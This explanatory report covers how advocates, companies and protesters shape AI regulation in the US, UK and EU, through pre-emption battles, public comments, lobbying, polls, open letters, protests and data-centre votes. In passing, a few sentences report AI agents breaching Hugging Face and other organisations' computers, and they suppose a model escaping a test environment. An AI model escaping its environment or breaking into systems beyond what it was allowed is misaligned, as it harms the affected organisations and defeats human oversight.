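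A coalition like this is harder to keep together behind a bill of its own. The drafters have to decide which harms the bill covers, who must comply and who enforces it, and each choice may drive away a supporter. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator who campaigned against the moratorium, wants Texas to remain a "light touch" state that protects children. Many of the liberal groups on her side want far more regulation. Blackburn wanted federal laws that would themselves pre-empt state laws on children's safety and privacy. When a federal AI bill appeared in 2026, groups that want stricter rules split over it.

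Narrow bills have a better chance of passing. Supporters of the Take It Down Act had to agree about only one harm, the spread of sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent, and the act passed in 2025 with wide support from both parties.

### What the executive branch did instead

The Senate vote kept the moratorium out of one law but did not stop the administration from pursuing the same aim. Within weeks, the White House published an AI plan that opposed giving AI-related federal funds to states with "burdensome" AI rules, according to Common Dreams. This resembled Cruz's condition on broadband money.

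In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez (2025), who opposes the idea. The next day Trump supported them in a post complaining of overregulation by states. A defence bill has to pass, but unlike a reconciliation bill it can face a filibuster, so Senate Democrats had more power to block it. The attempt failed, the second defeat in five months, Quartz reported. Technology and AI companies had spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of that year, though not all of it on pre-emption. A year later, supporters of stricter rules were also trying to use the defence bill, and the House leaders of both parties backed adding limits on AI chip exports to it, according to Lau and colleagues.

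On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Butler replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but a court has to decide whether a state law is invalid. The administration had apparently won no such ruling by the end of November 2026.

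The White House could still put pressure on states. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that Fiefia's AI safety bill was "unfixable". A House committee had backed the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia says he withdrew it and will bring it back. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, so the White House's opposition doesn't seem to have hurt him much with those voters.

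Colorado went further and replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have been only part of the reason for the change, but if they helped, the law's opponents got much of what they wanted without an act of Congress or a court victory.

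In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that existing federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's original Act. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law.

Other states kept legislating. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May, but he signed it. A friendly administration helps a trade association much less than a federal statute would, because the association still has to fight bills in one state after another.

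### Congress in 2026

In a legislative framework dated 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Lobbyists who had spent a year lobbying the White House began to turn to legislators, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress* (2026).

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the pre-emption in court to get state measures struck down.

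In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers who train models above 10^26 operations. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, independent audits or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce laws that apply to everyone. These exemptions leave alone many of the laws that had united the 2025 coalition, so AI safety groups could not count on the same allies against this bill.

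After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan replaced the plan's ban on new state duties with "floor preemption" in her outline of 19 November. Federal law would override weaker state laws, but states could still require more than Congress did. Obernolte had not accepted the change by the end of the month, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues.

A federal floor would protect consumers in states with weak laws or none, but it wouldn't give companies the single standard they have asked for. Companies also have a good chance of stopping it. In January Democrats will have 56 senators, four too few to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 more Senate votes than Democrats will have, and up to 31 more in the House. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026)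 argues that the threat of a veto gives Congress a reason to choose light regulation.

Congress had not passed a general pre-emption of state AI laws by early December 2026. If trade associations block Trahan's bill, they will avoid stricter federal duties but remain subject to the state laws they wanted Congress to override.

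## How do outsiders influence the officials who write the rules?

Legislators often leave the details of a law to officials, because they rarely have the time or technical knowledge to settle them all and can agree more easily on a vague phrase than on an exact requirement. The effects of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to regulate banks, were largely unknown until agencies had written the specific regulations, according to *Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking*. An AI law might require developers to report "serious incidents" and leave an agency to decide whether that includes a model that escaped a test environment but did no damage. A group that wins the vote in the legislature can still lose much of what it wanted when officials write the rules.

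Agencies can also write rules under older laws, so outsiders have had reason to lobby them on AI even without a general federal AI law.

### How notice and comment works

US agencies make most binding rules through a procedure called notice and comment, which the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out:

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule.
2. Anyone may send written comments, usually through a public website.
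3. The agency considers the comments and responds to the significant ones.
4. It publishes the final rule, which opponents can challenge in court.

Comments get much of their influence from the agency's duty to respond to them. For decades, judges treated an agency's failure to answer a serious objection as a sign that the rule was arbitrary. In a 2015 case, the Supreme Court described responding as a duty under the Administrative Procedure Act (Levin 2025). A group that expects an agency to reject its objection may therefore still comment, so that the objection is on record if the rule goes to court.

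An agency can adopt a rule that nearly every commenter opposed if it answers their main objections. When the White House proposed changes to federal grants in 2026, the 52,322 comments that had been posted in full were overwhelmingly negative, but an expert quoted in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative* said the balance of opinion doesn't officially matter.

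The Act also lets agencies skip the procedure for military and foreign affairs, general statements of policy, and cases where they have "good cause", which courts have usually taken to mean something like an emergency. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) argue in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that the administration has stretched these exceptions. They cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that about 31 per cent of final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 had not gone through notice and comment.

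An agency that wants to act quickly can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and invites comments afterwards. The Commerce Department used one in January 2025 to restrict exports of advanced AI chips. In May, two days before the deadline for comments, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. One study that Hart-Curran and Kranz cite found that agencies had not finalised about 60 per cent of the interim final rules published since the early 1990s.

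### What commenters tell agencies about AI

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI companies overwhelm agencies with technical evidence in public comments. Companies might be expected to do this because they know more than anyone else about the models they build.

The researchers searched the Federal Register for AI terms and kept only dockets that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. This left 40 dockets from ten agencies, with 13,698 comments. The researchers discarded comments shorter than two pages, near-identical letters from mass campaigns, and extra attachments, leaving 2,664 to analyse.

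They then used a language model to find every source that the comments cited in links, footnotes or reference lists. They checked the model's results against 101 documents they had marked up by hand, and the two matched fairly well. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites, using fixed rules, academic databases, a second language model and manual coding. They then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length and for differences between dockets and organisations.

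Comments from businesses contained fewer citations for their length than comments from any other type of organisation. In the table, a value of 2 means twice as many citations as in a business comment of the same length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
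| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*The difference from businesses could be due to chance.

Tran and colleagues report that universities, governments and civil society cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. Their results clearly support this for research, but only civil society organisations and trade associations cited significantly more legal sources than businesses.

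The result for trade associations makes businesses look less passive, because a company can send a short comment based on its own experience and leave the legal argument to an association it helps fund. If officials read the two together, the industry's case may be much better documented than the company's comment suggests.

Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work either. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited themselves at least once, but 38 accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. About 42 per cent of citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and no type of commenter relied on them significantly more than another.

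The "honest brokers" in the title are experts who widen the choices in front of officials, while "issue advocates" argue for one of them. Tran and colleagues class civil society organisations as honest brokers because these organisations cite many kinds of source. This seems too generous, since an advocacy group can cite many kinds of source that all support its own position. The researchers did not record which policies the comments favoured or how they used their sources.

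The study also could not test whether the evidence influenced officials, because many of the 40 dockets have not produced a final rule to compare with the comments. Officials might have relied on the universities' research, or ignored it and listened to the companies.

### Do comments change the rules?

Researchers who have studied rulemaking on subjects other than AI disagree about how much comments matter. Some early work found little sign that businesses had an advantage. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) later compared almost 1,700 comments with more than 30 final rules from 1994 to 2001. It found that agencies changed rules in the direction businesses wanted but did not appear to do the same for other commenters.

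*Hearing, Not Heeding* (Love, 2026) covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the time that an agency cited a comment, it made no corresponding change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to make the rule easier to defend in court. Advocates therefore can't assume that a comment had any effect just because the final document discusses it at length.

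These findings are compatible. Most comments may achieve nothing while businesses still win a larger share of the changes that agencies do make.

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) matched 70,075 comments on 36 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings to the individual obligations the comments discussed, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. The agency revised 69 per cent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 per cent of the rest. But within a single rulemaking the difference was smaller and could have been chance, so the overall gap may only mean that controversial rules attract both comments and revisions. The agency was about as likely to revise an obligation that commenters supported as one they opposed.

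Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter in the sample had addressed, which suggests that agencies also revise rules for reasons other than comments. The true share is probably lower, because Fan and Yao could analyse only about a third of the comments on these rules. Many of the others were in attachments, which is how organisations often submit their comments.

Agencies are most likely to grant modest requests. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found that, on rules with a large economic impact, agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the policy. Agencies answered objections to a rule's legal basis in the most detail but rarely changed the policy because of them.

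Having varied allies may help too. Maraam Dwidar told Grossmann in *how bureaucrats make good policy* that she found agencies were especially likely to make changes for coalitions of varied organisations. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, cited by Tran and colleagues, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. A small AI group with one good engineer could write such a comment.

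Small groups find it harder to time their input. About 57 per cent of the obligations that the Treasury proposes appear in recognisable form in its final rules, compared with about 19 per cent at the Interior Department, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. One possible reason is that some agencies do most of their revising before they publish a proposal. The people such an agency consulted privately may already have given their views by the time it invites comments.

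### Who gets to meet officials?

Public Citizen made the most detailed count of AI lobbyists in Washington. It searched federal lobbying reports for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. In 2025, 3,570 lobbyists, or 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, reported working on at least one of these, up from 1,332 in 2022.

The figure counts anyone with even a single mention, and most of these people also lobbied on other subjects, so it does not show how many work full-time on AI. It includes lobbying of both Congress and agencies but leaves out anyone who described data-centre work only as "energy infrastructure".

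Many lobbyists have several clients. Counting each lobbyist once per client gives 6,110, which Sludge mistakenly reported as the number of lobbyists. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of these lobbyist-client pairs. The other 18 per cent included universities and unions as well as advocacy groups, so the share working for stricter AI rules must be smaller.

Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts 2025 spending on AI lobbying at a record $130 million. Any such figure is approximate, because lobbying reports give one total for all the issues a client lobbied on.

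The fullest count of AI lobbying in Britain comes from lgonza and a co-author, who went through the government's published lists of ministers' meetings from October 2024 to December 2025. They found at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry or its supporters across all departments, including 314 at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI. They put the ratio at DSIT at 8.7 industry voices for each voice from outside the industry. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside the industry had 28 combined.

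The authors' ties to ControlAI gave them a reason to look for a large imbalance. Their ratio also doesn't match their other numbers, since 314 meetings against 28 is about 11 to one. The total depends on how one counts the department's records. For example, DSIT (2025) lists Anthropic, AMD and Microsoft in three separate rows for 6 January 2025, each with the same stated purpose. Another count could give a different total but would probably still show an imbalance. The 530 is a minimum because the lists leave out special advisers and informal contact.

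Ministers held 90 meetings with executives from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the second half of 2024, according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*. Not all of the meetings were about AI.

Other industries have similar access in Britain. Treasury ministers had more meetings with two banks, HSBC and Barclays, than with all of civil society, including consumer and public interest groups, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025). The imbalance on AI may therefore reflect how British ministers normally treat large companies more than anything specific to AI.

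### When does access become capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains undue control over the people or rules that regulate it. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts on US AI policy how this might happen. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals.

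Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academics, for instance through research funding. Nine worried about companies controlling the information officials receive. Seven thought officials might defer to AI companies because of their prestige, and seven mentioned influence through the media.

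The interviews provide a list of things to look for, but they don't show how often each one happens or whether it has changed a rule. Tran and colleagues' results suggest that companies aren't using citations in public comments to overwhelm agencies with evidence, but companies have many other ways to reach officials, some of which don't appear in lobbying reports. According to Public Citizen, for example, a former chairman of the federal energy regulator has a consulting firm that represents data-centre companies in negotiations over the rules of a regional electricity market.

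Ministers and officials reply that meeting companies is part of their job, and lgonza accepts this. Officials need to know whether a rule is workable, and often only the companies can tell them. In a House of Lords debate on AI and copyright, the minister Baroness Jones called it unfair and unfounded to say that the government listens only to big technology companies. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close to Big* reports that Kyle, then the technology secretary, openly invited those companies to bring him their best ideas and prices.

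This is a good reason to meet Google, but it doesn't explain why everyone outside the industry got fewer meetings than Google. Smaller companies have complained too. The head of UKAI, a trade body for British AI firms, told City AM that its voice was not being heard.

Critics sometimes stretch the idea of capture too far. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* counts the argument that "regulation stifles innovation" as a means of capture, but the argument is sometimes true, and companies are entitled to make it. A rule that matches what an industry wanted is not proof of capture either, because officials may have reached the same view themselves. A stronger case would show that officials changed their plans after hearing from the industry, and that the public was worse off as a result.

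### The EU's code of practice

The European Union offers a rare chance to compare successive drafts of AI rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that follow it have a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

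The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the code, and independent experts led the working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants joined, including AI companies, academics and civil society organisations. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments on each. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

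Civil society had a formal place in drafting the code, but the companies had more direct access because developers had their own workshops with the experts writing it. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called this privileged access in *Coded for privileged access* (2025). The Commission justified the workshops by saying that these companies would be the ones carrying out the commitments.

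The biggest argument was about which risks companies would have to assess. The first draft included large-scale discrimination, but the March 2025 draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Civil society groups objected, as did members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act.

The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. It also tells companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Critics got back part of what the March draft had removed, but discrimination did not return to the main list.

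The final code also generally requires outside evaluators to test the riskiest models. A company is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. California's legislators had considered requiring outside evaluation of safety plans but dropped the idea.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The drafts show what changed, but not whose comments or meetings changed it. Companies, governments and civil society groups were pressing the experts at the same time.

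### The Omnibus

Companies also tried to delay the AI Act itself. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to pause important parts of it for two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. But in November the Commission proposed delaying the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws.

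Another reason, besides the companies' lobbying, was that the technical standards businesses needed in order to comply were late. The Commission argued that it would be unfair to enforce the rules without them. More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package, which they saw as a rollback of digital rights.

The AI part of the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These delays of 16 and 12 months gave the companies about half to two-thirds of the time they had asked for. The companies had also wanted to pause the duties on general-purpose models, but the Commission had not proposed to delay those.

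Reopening the law also let legislators add two bans that were not in the Commission's proposal. The final text bans AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026.

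## Do public campaigns and protests help?

A public campaign can change what people think about AI, or how much they care about it when they vote or call a legislator. Most Americans already want tighter control of AI, but few base their vote on it, so campaigners in the United States have more to gain from making people care than from changing their opinions. Local campaigns against data centres have been the best at making people care, though mostly by talking about electricity, water and noise.

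### What Americans think about AI

Two-thirds of voters in NBC's November 2026 exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. In an AP-NORC poll that autumn, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll the same autumn, two-thirds of respondents and 54 per cent of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

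The exact figures depend on the wording. In a CNBC poll, 52 per cent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress adopted safety rules, while 32 per cent wanted them to carry on so as not to fall behind China, according to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*. Each option included a reason, so the result may partly reflect which reason sounded better. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked whether AI would, on balance, be "more helpful or harmful for humanity". Only 43 per cent chose "harmful", while 36 per cent chose "helpful" and 20 per cent were unsure. Opinion may have worsened between June and November, but the two questions are too different to measure by how much.

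### How much they care

People can hold these views without voting on them. When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked after the election what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1 per cent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet 56 per cent of voters in the NBC exit poll called data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

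These results are compatible because a voter can call any number of issues a major factor but can rank only one first. Two more polls fit the same pattern: a September survey described in Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026) and an NBC poll cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

| Poll in 2026 | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | The single biggest issue facing the country | AI 1%; cost of living 29% |
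| Navigator Research, September | Priorities for the president and Congress, with several answers allowed | AI 16%; cost of living 60% |
| NBC, October | The most important issue facing the country | AI data centres 3% |
| NBC exit poll, November | How much data centres mattered to the vote for Congress | Crucial 23%; major factor 33% |
| Cygnal, November | What drove the vote | AI 1% |

Reason argues that the 3 per cent shows strength, because nobody would have named data centres in 2024 and because anger about them adds to anger about the cost of living. That seems fair, but people who vote because of their electricity bills don't necessarily want safety tests on frontier models.

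A legislator can often ignore what a large majority wants if few people vote on the issue. Suppose 70 per cent of the 300,000 voters in a district want stricter AI rules, but only 1 per cent of voters would choose a candidate for that reason. A legislator who opposes the rules then risks at most 3,000 votes, and some of those people would not have voted for her anyway. She may lose more votes by neglecting the cost of living, and AI companies will notice how she votes on the rules even if her constituents don't. Voters who want stricter rules also have no obvious party to turn to, as 49 per cent of respondents in the ABC poll trusted neither party to handle AI.

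Politicians respond when an issue becomes more important to voters. In Navigator's polling, the share of Americans who named AI as a priority rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 16 per cent in September, and opposition to a local data centre rose from 32 to 58 per cent. Governor Greg Abbott had said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but during his 2026 campaign, which he lost, he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and officials shut down the automatic system that issued them. A Washington Post study of candidates' online posts, cited by Brookings, found that both parties went from mostly praising data centres to mostly criticising them between 2024 and 2026.

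### Open letters

In an open letter of 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No major developer paused, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, the same year.

The letter may have made the dangers of AI easier to discuss. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction risk, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November. But ChatGPT had been released less than four months before the letter, and GPT-4 only eight days before it. Governments would probably have paid more attention to AI that year even without the letter.

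In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Within a year, legislators in both houses of Congress and in the House of Commons had introduced bills to ban superintelligence. They could cite the statement's well-known supporters, but we can't tell how much it contributed to the bills, because ControlAI wrote the British one and all three came after OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face.

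Signatures are also useful to other advocates later, as the 2023 extinction statement has been to ControlAI in its briefings.

### Emails and calls from constituents

Grassroots lobbying has better experimental evidence behind it than most campaign methods. For *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Daniel Bergan worked with advocacy groups in New Hampshire. The groups had supporters email randomly chosen state legislators, but not others, about a smoke-free workplace bill. The emails increased support for the groups' position by about 20 percentage points. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Richard Cole ran a similar experiment in Michigan with phone calls about a school bullying bill and found an effect of about 12 points.

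These effects are much larger than any Camp and colleagues found from visits by professional lobbyists. One likely reason is that legislators learn something about their own voters from constituents' messages, as New Mexico legislators did from the district polls.

The results may not carry over to lobbying Congress on AI. A member of New Hampshire's lower house represents about 3,300 people, so a few emails stand out. A member of the US House represents about 760,000 and gets far more mail. The two state bills also had less money and party pressure behind them than a federal AI bill would.

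The evidence on AI itself is thinner. Conservative activists sent senators messages against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, but many other groups were pressing senators at the same time, so we can't tell what the messages added. In Britain, constituents' emails seem to have produced only a few of the signatures ControlAI collected.

### Street protests and hunger strikes

Protests about the dangers of advanced AI have been small. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and two others fasted outside Google DeepMind's in London. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop developing more powerful AI. One of the London strikers, Michael Trazzi, asked only for a public promise from DeepMind's chief executive to pause if the other companies did, which he didn't get. Reichstadter ended his strike after about a month, and Anthropic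 continued developing more powerful AI.

A year later, the heads of some AI companies did call for a slowdown. The hunger strikers had asked for the same thing, but by then the companies' systems had broken into other organisations' computers, which is a more likely reason for the call than the hunger strikes.

Protests on other subjects have changed votes, but they were much larger than those about AI. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) studied the rallies held across the United States on 15 April 2009 by the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Rain, which had nothing to do with local politics, kept people away in some places, so the study could compare rainy districts with similar dry ones. Where the weather was good, the movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in 2010 and members of Congress voted more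 conservatively. Hundreds of thousands of people attended the rallies, which also recruited activists who kept working afterwards, so the study doesn't show what a few dozen people outside an office can achieve.

*Agenda Seeding* (2020), by Omar Wasow, compares peaceful and violent Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. Peaceful protests brought news coverage of civil rights, especially when police or bystanders attacked the marchers. In nearby counties, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. When protesters started the violence, news coverage and public concern shifted towards crime and disorder. Using data on rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the killing of Martin Luther King, Wasow estimates that violent protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters to the Republicans that year, possibly enough to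 decide the election.

That is a wide range, and the 1960s riots differed from anything that has happened over AI. AI campaigners can probably learn more from the finding that the way people protested changed what the news covered.

### Do radicals help moderates?

An extreme faction can change support for a moderate one in the same movement, which researchers call a radical flank effect. Support could rise because the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, or fall because the public blames them for what the radicals do.

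*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 people, on how a radical group affects support for a moderate one. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement. The researchers varied whether participants also read about a second group, and whether that group had radical aims or used radical tactics such as destroying property. Radical tactics made people more supportive of the moderate group, because it seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

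A moderate group may gain from a radical one even as the public becomes less sympathetic to their common cause. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used them, because fewer people identified with the protesters.

Both papers measured what people said after reading about protests. Neither studied legislators, who may not distinguish between two groups that both want to pause AI.

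In AI advocacy, the contrast could be between PauseAI, which requires its protests to be legal, and StopAI, whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Simpson and colleagues' result gives some reason to think the blockades make PauseAI look moderate. But it also suggests that PauseAI's demand for a global halt does little to help groups that want audits, because those groups and PauseAI disagree about aims.

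### Local opposition to data centres

Campaigns against data centres have won more votes than any other public campaign about AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, 2026). Voters approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones. Trenton, Ohio, banned data centres above 25 megawatts with 80 per cent of the vote (WVXU, *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026).

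The results will affect future projects more than current ones. WVXU expects Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead. Some measures last only 180 days. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* adds that owners of existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents, since they will face less new competition. Companies may also build in another state.

Most opponents of data centers are not mainly worried about what AI systems might do. In an August survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, people explained their views in their own words. The environment was mentioned by 28 per cent, quality of life by 15 per cent, distrust of AI or the industry by 13 per cent and utility costs by 10 per cent. When Navigator asked about concerns directly, 44 per cent chose energy use and higher bills, so costs may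 matter more than the August survey suggests.

Opposition to data centres is somewhat higher when they are for AI. When Echelon asked the same people about data centres in their community, 53 per cent opposed one that would power online searches and video, and 62 per cent opposed one that would power AI.

Echelon also tested how firmly people held these views by showing them six arguments in favour of data centres and then asking again. Opposition to an AI data centre fell only from 62 to 58 per cent. The most popular argument, about local tax revenue, convinced 42 per cent. The test had no control group, and between the two questions people rated six criticisms of data centres as true or false, which may have cancelled out some of the arguments' effect. Still, the industry would need a much bigger change to win a local vote.

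Among groups that want safety rules, those that want AI development to slow down gain a little from any limit on computing power. Those that want audits and incident reports gain only indirectly, if politicians start to treat AI as an issue that can lose them an election. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, thinks this has already happened, and told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear voters more than the industry's election money.

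But politicians can satisfy most opponents of data centres without regulating AI models. President Trump has said that developers should compensate communities and supply their own electricity. If companies did both, many people who voted for limits in November might lose interest. Legislators also have limited time, so a bill about electricity prices could displace one about frontier developers. Safety groups would do well to attach their own requests while the subject is popular, as the head of the Alliance for Secure AI did when he linked data centres to fears about jobs and the power of technology companies.

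### Should campaigns talk about extinction?

Some advocates think campaigners should say plainly that AI could kill everyone. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that people who believe this but voice only milder worries make the danger sound less serious than they think it is. A legislator who hears only about deepfakes has no reason to consider a treaty or a ban. Repeating the warning may also make it safer for others to repeat, which is how García Martínez describes ControlAI's experience in Parliament. At least one successful politician has been willing to raise the subject publicly. Senator Jon Ossoff mentioned the risk of human extinction in his victory speech in November 2026.

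Others think such warnings make advocates less credible. Nobody can show in advance that AI would cause extinction, and advocates who say it would may find it harder to be taken seriously on audits. Opponents can also dismiss everyone in the field at once, as Trump did when he called warnings about AI a "hoax". When the 2023 pause letter came out, researchers who work on AI's present harms, including Timnit Gebru, complained that talk of hypothetical dangers distracted from those harms.

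Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge of distraction in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence against Gebru's objection with regard to public opinion, but it doesn't show whether readers, or legislators, trusted the people who gave the warnings.

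Polls suggest that extinction is not the best opening for a general audience. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65 per cent saw a high risk to many jobs, but only 33 per cent, and 24 per cent of Republicans, saw a high risk of extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Losing control of AI is the main way that people like Soares expect it to cause extinction, so a campaigner can raise the same danger by talking about human control, which most people already think is important. Talking about extinction directly may put off fewer people in a private briefing, where there is time to explain the argument and answer objections.

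### Violence and law-breaking

Most law-breaking by AI protesters has been peaceful. For example, police arrested several StopAI members for blockading OpenAI's offices. Individuals have also made violent attacks and threats. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man who had helped found StopAI. The group said he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence. It expelled him and warned the police.

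In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and police arrested a suspect. PauseAI condemned the attack. According to California Insider, Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a local data centre, said the same month that someone had shot at his home and left a note reading "no data centers". The note gives a likely motive but doesn't connect the attack to any organised campaign.

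Simpson and colleagues' experiments are poor evidence that violence helps moderates, even though the radical tactics they tested included destroying property. Their participants read about groups they had no reason to fear, while Wasow's study of real elections found that violence by protesters helped their opponents. Violence also gives companies and legislators a good reason to stop meeting strangers, and groups like ControlAI depend on those meetings. Shooting at a councillor's home is wrong regardless of its effect on the polls.

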